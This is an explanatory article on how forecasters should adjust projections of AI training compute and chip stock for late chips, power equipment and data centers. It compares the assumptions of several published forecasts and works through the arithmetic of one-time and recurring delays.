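# Adjusting AI compute projections for late chips, power and data centers

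## What a compute projection measures and where delays enter

AI systems such as ChatGPT learn from data by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called "compute", on specialized chips. A compute projection is a forecast of how much compute AI developers will have, or will spend on their largest models, by some future date. Researchers make these projections because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better. Compute for training the leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Forecasters extend this trend, and some use the result to estimate when AI might match people at most intellectual work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

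Growth in AI compute depends on making chips, constructing data centers and supplying electricity on the scale of a city, and any of these can happen late. How much a delay affects a forecast depends partly on what is being projected, because the same delay can hold back one quantity and leave another unchanged.

### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

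Training compute usually means the FLOP used to train the final version of a system, as defined in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. It excludes experiments, abandoned runs and answering users' questions, which all use the same chips.

The compute stock is all the AI computing capacity that a company, or the world, has installed at a given time. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chips with the same specification can still perform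 differently in practice. The sales figures behind the stock are also estimates, and the top of most of Epoch's ranges for them is about twice the bottom.

A growth factor is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A factor of 4 means fourfold growth in one year and sixteenfold in two.

Data center builders mostly give capacity in watts. IT power is what the computing hardware can draw. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI puts at 20 to 50 percent of IT power. If a company announces one gigawatt and means facility power, only about 770 megawatts reach the computers at a typical ratio of facility to IT power, 1.3. Both figures describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of it because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance.

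### Four factors multiplied together

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, analysts can often work it out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × length of the run

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the figure, using this formula or counting a model's operations directly from its design. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve over the whole run. It is well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

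The page works through an early case, OpenAI's image model iGPT-L. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days of work, equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days or 2,500 chips running for one day. At a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, 86,400 seconds per day and an assumed 30 percent utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Grok 4 can serve as a check in the other direction, from total compute to run length. Epoch puts its cluster at about 100,000 H100-equivalents. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilization, that cluster would need around 145 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a believable length for a run of that size.

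Hardware delays can affect any of the factors. Late deliveries reduce the number of chips, a late chip generation leaves the developer with slower ones, and rushing to bring a cluster up may lower utilization. But a developer can make up a shortfall in one factor with another. Suppose a developer plans to train on 100,000 chips for six months, and half the chips arrive three months late. If it starts with the first half and adds the rest when they arrive, which Epoch AI believes is possible with engineering effort, the run loses a quarter of its compute, and another month and a half of training restores it.

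### Why training compute can outgrow the stock

World chip supply has grown more slowly than training compute. In late 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, half the growth factor for training compute. Training compute can't outgrow chip supply indefinitely, but developers have had several ways to make it do so for a while.

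Developers can increase training compute by training for longer. Epoch AI attributed the growth in training compute since 2018 to the number of chips per run, which grew 1.69 times a year, the speed of each chip, which grew 1.41 times, and the length of the run, which grew 1.53 times. Utilization seemed to contribute a little, perhaps 1.1 times a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year between 2019 and 2025, while the compute of the largest training runs grew 4.2 times. Counting only company-owned clusters, and each chip at its fastest number format, raises cluster growth to 3.0 times a year, which closes part of the gap. Multiplying that by the paper's estimate of 1.4 times a year for longer runs gives 4.2.

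Pilz and his co-authors also found that, throughout the period, the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A developer could therefore also have raised training compute by giving a single run a larger part of a machine it already had. The tenfold margin is a rough figure because their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest runs.

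The other way around the limit is to take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world stock tripled, but that OpenAI still had only 10 to 15 percent of the operational total at the end of the year.

Utilization, training run length and a developer's share of the world's compute all have limits. Utilization cannot pass 100 percent. Epoch AI estimates that once a run would last more than about nine months, a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. On trend, runs would reach that length around 2027 (Epoch's range is 2025 to 2029). In Epoch's illustration of the limit on share, two companies that start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow a third faster than everyone else hold about 80 percent of it within five years.

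While a developer can still lengthen training runs or take chips from other uses, delays to data centers around the world may barely slow the growth of its training compute. Once it has exhausted those options, its training compute can grow only as fast as its working hardware, so late hardware delays that growth too.

### From the chip factory to the training run

A factory takes months to etch a batch of AI processors onto a silicon wafer. Meanwhile, another manufacturer builds stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside each processor and feeds it data. A packaging plant then joins the two. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity therefore delays the finished chip.

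New chip designs add another risk, because buyers may wait for them. Epoch AI saw some signs in 2026 that the growth of new capacity was slowing. The signs were not statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next design, Rubin, but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

A server maker mounts the finished chips in racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of them and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. A data center operator then receives the racks, installs them and connects them to one another. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to get from delivery to first revenue. By late 2025 it took weeks.

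Because chips take time to go into service after they are sold, the working stock can be much smaller than total sales. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go into service, about 16 million were running by then; if they take two, about 12 million. Nvidia may also book a sale when the chip goes to a server maker, before any data center has received it, which would lengthen the delay. A forecaster who treats sales as working capacity is assuming, possibly without noticing, that there is no delay.

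Meanwhile, the data center is being built. Epoch AI dates construction from satellite images and permits. By default, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the images show no cooling or power equipment by then, it postpones the estimated date until they do. If a building is late, it is hard to use an existing one instead, because racks this dense need liquid cooling and most older halls rely on fans and air conditioning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from breaking ground to one gigawatt of facility power across the sites tracked, though several end dates were still projections at publication.

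Supplying power is a third line of work, and often the slowest. Quartz (2026) reported average waits of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the units that step up a generator's voltage. Waits for gas turbines had reached as long as seven years, and new transmission lines take five to ten years. Developers look for ways to avoid these waits. For example, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas generators and draw on the grid later.

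Chips, building and power only have to meet at the end, which gives a simple rule:

first operation = the latest of (chips delivered, building ready, power connected) + installation time

So delays on separate lines do not add up. If power comes six months late, chips that are three months late add no further delay, and a small slip on a line with slack does not delay the project. But the whole project is on time only if every line is. If three independent lines each have an 80 percent chance of meeting their date, the chance that all three do is only about 51 percent.

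The training run then takes months, and the model is released after that. Training-compute datasets usually date a model by its publication, so a cluster that starts late affects the training-compute curve well after it affects the curve of working hardware.

### Long lead times, slips and announcements

Lead time is the planned time from committing to a project to using it, while a slip is the time between the promised date and the actual one. The 128-week wait for a transformer is a lead time, and it does not delay a developer who orders 128 weeks ahead. It causes a slip if the developer promised a date that assumed a shorter wait, or if the manufacturer misses its own date. A quoted lead time may also be longer than the work requires. Contractors reportedly told xAI that its first Colossus cluster would take two years, but xAI had it running in 122 days.

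Measuring a slip therefore requires a promised date and an arrival date for the same thing, and announcements often include neither. Announced capacity is what a developer says it will build by some date, and delivered capacity is what is running on that date. Large sites open in stages, and companies do not always say which stage a date refers to. Some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, and others when its computers are online. In November 2026 the campus that Amazon is building for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in service out of a planned 1,925, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The rest is not late, because it is due to be completed in 2028.

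Microsoft's Fairwater project is harder to classify. In November 2025 Epoch expected it to be fully running by September 2027. A year later, Epoch's ranking listed what is apparently the same site, in Wisconsin, as finishing in the second quarter of 2028, seven to nine months after the earlier date. Both dates are Epoch's outside estimates, based on permits and construction progress, so the change could mean that the work has fallen behind, that the plan has grown, or that the earlier estimate was too optimistic.

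### A cluster due in January

Suppose a developer plans to switch on a large new cluster in January 2027, but a late electrical transformer delays the start until July. The chips were delivered on time, so the count of chips sold does not change, but the stock of working chips is lower than expected for six months. A forecaster who has published a figure for the largest training run in January 2030 has to decide whether to change it.

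The projection for January 2030 may not need to change. If the developer's later clusters are on other sites with their own power supplies, they can arrive on schedule, and by 2030 the late cluster is a small part of the total. But if each expansion depends on the one before, for the revenue that pays for it or the crews that build it, everything after January 2027 moves back six months. The projection for January 2030 should then be the old projection for July 2029, which is half as large if the annual growth factor is 4. This is a one-time delay. In the worst case, the transformer shortage persists and each new cluster falls further behind its date than the last. This recurring delay lowers the growth factor, so the gap between the old projection and the real figure widens every year.

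In July 2027 all three cases look the same from outside: one cluster, six months late.

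## Which delays the main projections already include

Before lowering a 2030 projection because electrical transformers are late, a forecaster needs to know whether the projection already accounts for such delays. Some projections extrapolate from machines already in operation, some of which were presumably late too. Others add up what companies and factories plan to build and assume it will all be finished on time. A six-month delay therefore calls for a different correction to each kind of projection.

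### Counting a delay twice

A projection fitted to the dates when past clusters opened already includes the usual delays. For example, if every large cluster has opened six months late while cluster size has grown fourfold a year, a line through the actual opening dates runs six months behind a line through the promised dates. Extended to 2030, it projects the size of the clusters that will be open by then. A forecaster who moves it back another six months because data centers tend to open late counts the same delay twice, which halves the 2030 figure.

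Only unusual delay should come off such a trend:

deduction = slip expected from now on − usual slip in the years behind the trend

If clusters now open nine months late instead of six, the extra three months lower the 2030 figure by a factor of about 1.4. If developers improve and open them only three months late, the figure should rise by the same factor. A forecast based on promised opening dates includes no delay, so the full nine months must be deducted, which lowers the figure by a factor of 2.8.

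The typical delay among the machines in a trend is hard to estimate because doing so requires each machine's promised date, while researchers need only the opening dates to fit the trend line. Even without an estimate, a forecaster can ask whether the kind of delay they are considering was already common during the period the data cover.

### Lines through finished machines

The growth factor of 2.5 a year for leading clusters, from Pilz and colleagues, is the clearest example of a trend that already includes past delays. They collected 825 systems but excluded 113 that were still only planned in March 2025, along with others that failed their criteria. They then fitted the trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest on the day they opened. Including the planned systems would have mixed promised capacity with delivered capacity. Those systems would have added about 920,000 H100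 chips, more than the 830,000 H100s and H200s listed as running in the dataset.

If anything, the opening dates run slightly late. Pilz and his co-authors could rarely establish when a machine started running, so they mostly used the date it was first reported to exist. They expect most of these dates to fall a few weeks to a few months after the real start. A steady lag like this shifts the trend line later without changing its slope.

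To project forward, they took the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus with its 200,000 chips, and multiplied. On their figures the leading machine of June 2027 performs like a million H100s and needs 1 gigawatt, and the one a year later performs like three million and needs 2 gigawatts. By June 2030 the leader performs like 20 million H100s, contains two million chips, costs $200 billion in hardware and needs 9 gigawatts. (The H100 comparison here uses 16-bit arithmetic, not 8-bit.)

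They call this method simplistic, and its result depends heavily on the starting machine. Extending the same trend from the leader of June 2024, a Meta cluster of about 24,600 H100s, gives a leader of only 49,000 by March 2025. Starting from the leader of June 2022, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer, gives 181,000, close to what Colossus had. The two estimates differ by almost a year and a half of growth, so the choice of starting machine can matter more than a six-month slip.

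Pilz and his co-authors expect power to be the main obstacle, but they did not adjust their projected trend for it. They think a 2-gigawatt machine in 2028 is likely feasible, but that a 9-gigawatt one in 2030 would probably face severe problems with permits and equipment, which might push companies to spread training runs over several sites. The leading machines behind the trend needed between about 13 megawatts (in 2019) and 300 megawatts (in 2025), so any delays already in the trend come from machines of that size. If a 9-gigawatt site is late for reasons that never affected a 300-megawatt site, a forecaster can deduct that delay without counting it twice.

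Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends the trend in training compute directly. As a baseline, Epoch measures recent growth, examines its causes and assumes it will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, a thousand times as much as the leading models of 2025. Training them will require about 10 gigawatts of power and clusters costing around $200 billion. Epoch says the "likeliest outcome" is that present trends mostly continue.

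In support, they point out that extending the 2020 trend could have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy, despite any delays in those four years. They concede that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be unmanageable by 2030, but expect that developers could split runs across sites or get power quickly from solar panels with batteries or off-grid gas generators. Spending plans also matched the trend until at least 2028. There were no such plans to check against for 2029 and 2030, so the projection for those years relies more heavily on the trend.

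Developers can make up for late chips by training for longer, so a trend in training compute includes only the delays they failed to work around. If they run out of workarounds, growth could slow even if hardware delays get no worse, and a forecaster would be right to deduct that slowdown from the trend.

Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check on how soon that might happen. In 2025 it estimated that a frontier training run, while in progress, used about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI capacity, and it expected that capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year. It also cited reports that runs had settled at around two months. If they stay that long and their compute grows fourfold a year, the low end of the trend, one run would need about 40 percent of world capacity after five years. Epoch has since estimated that capacity across all the major chip designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year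 since 2022. At that rate, one run would need only about 7 percent after five years, which leaves much more room to absorb late deliveries, though chip sales were growing more slowly than that by late 2026.

### What could happen and what probably will

A year before *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) addressed a different question, whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year if developers were willing to pay for it. It estimated how far four inputs could scale by 2030 and how large a training run each would allow, giving ranges as 80 percent confidence intervals.

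| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for one run | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

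Tokens are the word fragments, or their equivalents in images and sound, that a model learns from. Latency is the minimum time that one batch of data takes to pass through the model. Because many batches have to go one after another, latency limits how many fit in a run of a given length. Late hardware doesn't directly change the limits set by tokens or latency, so only the power and chips rows matter for delays.

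Taking the four together, Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be possible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. It expected power to run short first and chips second. Extending the past trend gives about the same figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and six years of growth at 4.1 times a year multiplies that by nearly 5,000.

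Epoch's power estimate shows where a delay would affect the projection. Llama's 16,000 chips needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch assumed that by 2030 chips would be four times as efficient, that training in 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so a run with 5,000 times the compute needs about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts.

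On the supply side, Epoch assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15 percent a year, from about 40 gigawatts in 2024 to 90 gigawatts in 2030. Ordinary computing would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might hold a third of that and put 80 percent of its share, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run.

That leaves little slack. Total capacity grows 15 percent a year. If the whole expansion ran a year late while ordinary computing grew on schedule, capacity in 2030 would be about 80 gigawatts. AI gets only what ordinary computing leaves over, so it would have 20 gigawatts instead of 30. The largest run would get about 5, less than the 6 it needs. Chips had more slack, because the central estimate of 100 million H100-equivalents would support a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than four times the target.

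Epoch's projection of 15 percent annual growth in US data center capacity already allows for some delay. Capacity grew about 20 percent a year from 2019 to 2023, and plans for 2024 and 2025 implied 32 percent if builders finished on time. Epoch chose a lower rate, close to utilities' and analysts' forecasts, partly because grid connections and transformers take years to arrive. For chips, it assumed that production would grow 30 to 100 percent a year. That range matches the recent expansion of chip packaging, but the forecast also relies on manufacturers' plans, including a promise by the chipmaker TSMC to raise packaging capacity 60 percent a year through 2026.

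The model also correlates power growth with the length of training runs, on the reasoning that developers short of power would train for longer. That reasoning implies a negative correlation, but the published one is positive (0.5), so the model pairs slow power growth with shorter runs. A negative correlation would make the estimate less sensitive to power delays.

Epoch left open whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to build such a cluster, so this is not a forecast that anyone will build one. The largest training run will be the smaller of what developers want to pay for and what supply allows. Suppose developers certainly want 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and supply is equally likely to allow 1 × 10²⁹ or 3 × 10²⁹. Average supply then matches what developers want, but the average run is only 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, because the run is limited to 1 × 10²⁹ when supply is short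 and stays at 2 × 10²⁹ when there is extra.

A delay can lower the compute that supply allows, but it reduces the largest training run only if supply is the binding limit. If supply would allow ten times what developers want, a six-month delay makes no difference to the largest run. Subtracting delays from 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as if it were an expected value skips the step of estimating how much developers will want to build.

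In *AI in 2030*, the expected run was 10²⁹ FLOP, half the size that Epoch had judged feasible a year earlier, but it needed 10 gigawatts instead of 6. One likely reason for the higher power is the length of the runs. The 2024 estimate assumed that runs would become three times as long, and without that assumption the same method gives about 9 gigawatts for a 10²⁹ FLOP run.

### Scenarios and chip factories

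Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched a much larger buildout in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which had about 10,000 H100-equivalents and used about 10 megawatts, and multiplied both figures by ten every two years, or by about 3.2 each year. That gives clusters of 1 gigawatt around 2026, 10 gigawatts around 2028 and 100 gigawatts around 2030. The 2030 cluster would have 100 million H100-equivalents, cost more than a trillion dollars and use over a fifth of US electricity production.

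Aschenbrenner saw power as the tightest constraint, but argued that the United States could meet it with natural gas if companies and the government chose to and cleared the regulatory obstacles. His scenario therefore includes no delay for permits or grid connections. The largest AI sites did reach about a gigawatt in 2026, but the later steps depend on a political and industrial effort that has no track record yet. His figures also keep power at about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout. If efficiency instead improved 1.34 times a year, as it did in the clusters that Pilz and his co-authors studied, 100 million H100-equivalents would need roughly 10 gigawatts by 2030 rather than 100. A forecaster who applied power delays to the full 100 gigawatts would then overstate the problem.

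The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Compute Forecast* in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. The forecast models how much AI computing power the chip supply chain could produce given its bottlenecks. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, about 2.25 times a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents.

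That growth factor is well below the 3.3 that Epoch later measured for the years since 2022, so the forecast already includes a slower chip supply. Deducting for a shortage of memory or packaging would risk counting it twice. But because the growth rate comes from chip production, it does not obviously allow for chips that sit waiting for a building or a grid connection. The forecast implies a stock of about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch's figures of 20 million sold and 12 to 16 million running. It looks slightly low if "available" compute means chips sold, and somewhat high if it means chips switched on.

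The group has apparently become more cautious since. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that draws heavily on the AI 2027 one, cites the group's 2025 estimate that global AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030, but reports that the group's forthcoming work projects somewhat slower growth. In Europe 2031's path, growth falls from 3.4 times a year historically to about 2.2 now and 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Deducting for lithography from that path would count the shortage twice.

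### What to deduct from each

| Projection | What grows, per year | Delay already included | What to deduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading cluster, 2.5× | Ordinary slips of clusters up to about 300 megawatts | Unusual delay, especially in supplying gigawatts to one site |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Training compute, 4–5× | Ordinary slips, after developers' workarounds | Unusual delay, or the loss of workarounds |
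| Epoch AI, 2024 | Feasible training compute, 4× | Cautious growth in power; chip supply partly from plans | Nothing until the ceiling has become an expected value; then delay beyond its assumptions |
| Aschenbrenner | Largest cluster, about 3.2× | None for the later steps | The whole expected slip |
| AI 2027 | World stock, 2.25× | Chip supply bottlenecks | Waits for buildings and power |

Companies' own plans belong in the same category as Aschenbrenner's scenario. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts that its data center capacity will rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, capacity has to grow 2.5-fold a year, slower than the threefold annual growth from 2023 to 2025. Such a plan may already allow for delays, but outsiders can't tell, so they should start by deducting the whole expected delay.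 If everything arrives six months late, OpenAI will end 2027 with about 7.6 gigawatts.

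## Calculating the effect of one late delivery and of repeated slips

The effect of a delay depends mostly on whether it happens once or at every expansion. If compute grows fourfold a year, a single six-month delay halves projected compute at every later date, while a six-month delay at every yearly expansion cuts growth to about 2.5-fold a year. If the growth trend already includes ordinary delays, only the extra delay lowers the projection.

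### One delay

Suppose planned compute multiplies by g every year, so that after t years it is g^t times today's level. If everything arrives d years late, the compute running at time t is the amount that the plan had for time t − d:

compute at time t = g^(t − d) = planned compute ÷ g^d

The divisor does not depend on t, so the projection falls by the same factor at every later date. Every milestone, such as the first training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, arrives d years late whether compute grows twofold or tenfold a year.

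The annual growth factor depends on which quantity the forecaster is projecting. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. It also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Chip sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

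| Quantity | Growth factor | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5 | ÷ 1.3 | ÷ 1.6 | ÷ 2.5 |
| Largest single site | 3.3 | ÷ 1.3 | ÷ 1.8 | ÷ 3.3 |
| Common planning figure | 4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 2 | ÷ 4 |
| Training compute | 5 | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 2.2 | ÷ 5 |

The estimated loss from a six-month hardware delay therefore depends on the measure used. Chip sales would show a drop of 37 percent, and training compute a drop of 55 percent.

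Usually only some of the hardware is late. If a fraction f of all new capacity arrives d years late and the rest arrives on time, then

stock = planned stock × (1 − f + f ÷ g^d)

If 40 percent of capacity runs six months late and the planned stock grows fourfold a year, the actual stock is 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.8 of the plan. That puts the total about two months behind schedule. The stock still grows fourfold a year as long as the late fraction and the length of the delay stay the same.

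### A slip at every round

Now suppose a developer expands in rounds, and each round can start only when the one before has finished. The plan allows T years per round, during which compute multiplies by g^T. If every round takes s years longer, compute still multiplies by g^T per round, but each round now lasts T + s years. Spread over a year, the growth factor becomes

new growth factor = g^(T ÷ (T + s))

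If every twelve-month round slips by three months, compute grows by a factor of 4^(12 ÷ 15) = 4^0.8, or about 3.0, per year. In five years the developer completes only four rounds, so compute grows 4⁴ = 256-fold instead of 4⁵ = 1,024-fold. The table compares slips of the same length under both formulas, assuming fourfold annual growth without delays.

| Slip | One-time: growth over five years | In every planned year: growth factor | In every planned year: growth over five years |
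|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024-fold | 4.0 | 1,024-fold |
| 1 month | 912-fold | 3.6 | 601-fold |
| 3 months | 724-fold | 3.0 | 256-fold |
| 6 months | 512-fold | 2.5 | 102-fold |
| 12 months | 256-fold | 2.0 | 32-fold |

A single one-year delay and a recurring three-month slip both result in 256-fold growth in compute after five years. The single delay reduces compute more until then, but the recurring slip reduces it more afterward. After ten years, the developer with the recurring slip has a quarter as much compute as the one that lost a year at the start.

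A recurring slip also delays distant milestones more than near ones. If every twelve months of planned progress takes fifteen, a milestone planned for two years from now arrives six months late and one planned for eight years from now arrives two years late. Slower growth from any cause has this effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028, in a model that ties growth in AI capability to growth in compute. The projected date for AI to complete month-long software tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033. The date for completing them 80 percent of the time, which was already further off, moved seven years later.

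Repeated slips lower growth less when rounds are longer. If every two-year round slips by three months, an annual growth factor of 4 falls only to 3.4, because the delay occurs half as often as it would with one-year rounds.

A one-time delay is easy to mistake for a recurring one. Suppose a developer promises clusters for January 2027, January 2028 and January 2029, and they open in April of each year. Each is three months late, but the growth factor is still 4. If they instead open in April 2027, July 2028 and October 2029, each round has delayed the next, and the formula for recurring slips applies. Forecasters should therefore compare arrival dates with the original plan. If the developer reissues its schedule after every delay, and forecasters use the latest version, the second pattern will also look like a constant three-month delay.

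Intel's chips in the 2010s are an example of a recurring slip. Intel had introduced a new generation every two years, but in July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said the cadence of the last two transitions was "closer to 2½ years than two", as Fortune (2015) reported. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* raised the possibility that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was faltering. A six-month slip on every two-year interval gives an exponent of 0.8, the same as a three-month slip on every twelve-month interval. If each generation doubles the transistor count, the annual growth factor falls from 1.41 to 1.32, and the count grows 16-fold in a decade instead of 32-fold.

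### Lead times that grow with scale

Growth can also slow when nobody misses a deadline. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that bigger expansions take longer to plan and build, and that this will slow the growth of AI companies' compute. They define lead time as the time from planning a new AI model project to deploying the model, and estimate it for each scale of investment.

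| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time (years) | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | Cloud companies take reservations hours or days ahead |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 | Meta needed six months to add 10,000 chips |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 | xAI's 122 days for Colossus was an exception |
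| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 | The largest US power plants have taken 2 to 6 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 | Equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 | About 3 years for TSMC's Arizona plant, before permits |

Edelman and Ho conclude from this that lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in compute. A straight line through the middle of each row rises by about that much, but the estimate depends heavily on the new chip factory. Without that row, the line rises by only about nine months per tenfold increase.

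Other evidence supports the chip factory estimate better than the data center one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years for building a chip plant, close to Edelman and Ho's figure. But the largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, not counting any planning before site work starts. Edelman and Ho's longest data center example was Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which they expected in late 2029 or 2030. By June 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

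### Checking the move from 2030 to 2035

Edelman and Ho apply their rule to OpenAI. They estimate that it had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. They based the growth factor on just two figures, annual compute spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They write that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

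The 2030 date is easy to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, and at 2.2-fold a year it takes

log(67) ÷ log(2.2) = 5.3 years

Counting from mid-2025, that ends in late 2030. The same 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfolds (log₁₀(67) = 1.8). At one extra year of lead time per tenfold, the cluster should arrive 1.8 years later, in 2032. Lead times rise faster near the top of Edelman and Ho's table, by about two years between the rows for a very large data center and a new chip factory. Even at that steeper rate, the total delay is about three years, which moves the arrival only to 2033.

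The rest of the delay comes from the added lead times, which Edelman and Ho say "accumulate", without writing out the calculation. Their date follows if OpenAI expands in yearly rounds of 2.2-fold, each round waits for the last, and each takes longer by the total lead time added so far. A tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, and 2.2-fold is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so every round takes about four months longer than the one before. By the time the stock reaches a trillion dollars, a round takes 1.8 years longer than it did in 2025. The average round is therefore 0.9 years longer, and 5.3 such rounds add 4.9 years, which puts the cluster in 2035.

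If the longer lead time delays each cluster once, the growth factor falls from 2.2 to 1.8 and stays there. If it lengthens every round in a chain, the growth factor keeps falling, to about 1.3 by the time the cluster opens.

Edelman and Ho are also inconsistent about the rate. Their main estimate is around a year per tenfold increase, but near the end they suggest that lead times might increase by "only" 4 months instead of 8, as if 8 months were the main estimate. The choice of rate matters less than whether the delays accumulate, as the next table shows.

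| Lead time added per tenfold | Added once | Added to every yearly round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.6 years late (2031) | 1.6 years late (2032) |
| 8 months | 1.2 years late (2032) | 3.2 years late (2034) |
| 12 months | 1.8 years late (2032) | 4.9 years late (2035) |

### Whether each expansion waits for the last

Longer lead times slow growth only if something stops developers from ordering earlier to compensate. Edelman and Ho argue that investors' caution will do so. The second phase of xAI's Colossus already needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and nobody knows what returns a cluster a hundred times larger would bring. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for one step, see what it earns and then decide about the next. As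 lead times grow, they wait longer to see what each step earns.

This is a reasonable explanation of why expansions might queue, but it fits poorly with yearly rounds. Edelman and Ho estimate that an expansion costing $10 to $30 billion takes two to three years. OpenAI's stock was already around $15 billion and more than doubling every year. To grow that fast with one expansion at a time, it would have had to expand about sevenfold in each. OpenAI more likely had several expansions under way at once. When expansions overlap, a longer lead time delays each one by the amount of the increase, so the total delay is closer to two years than five.

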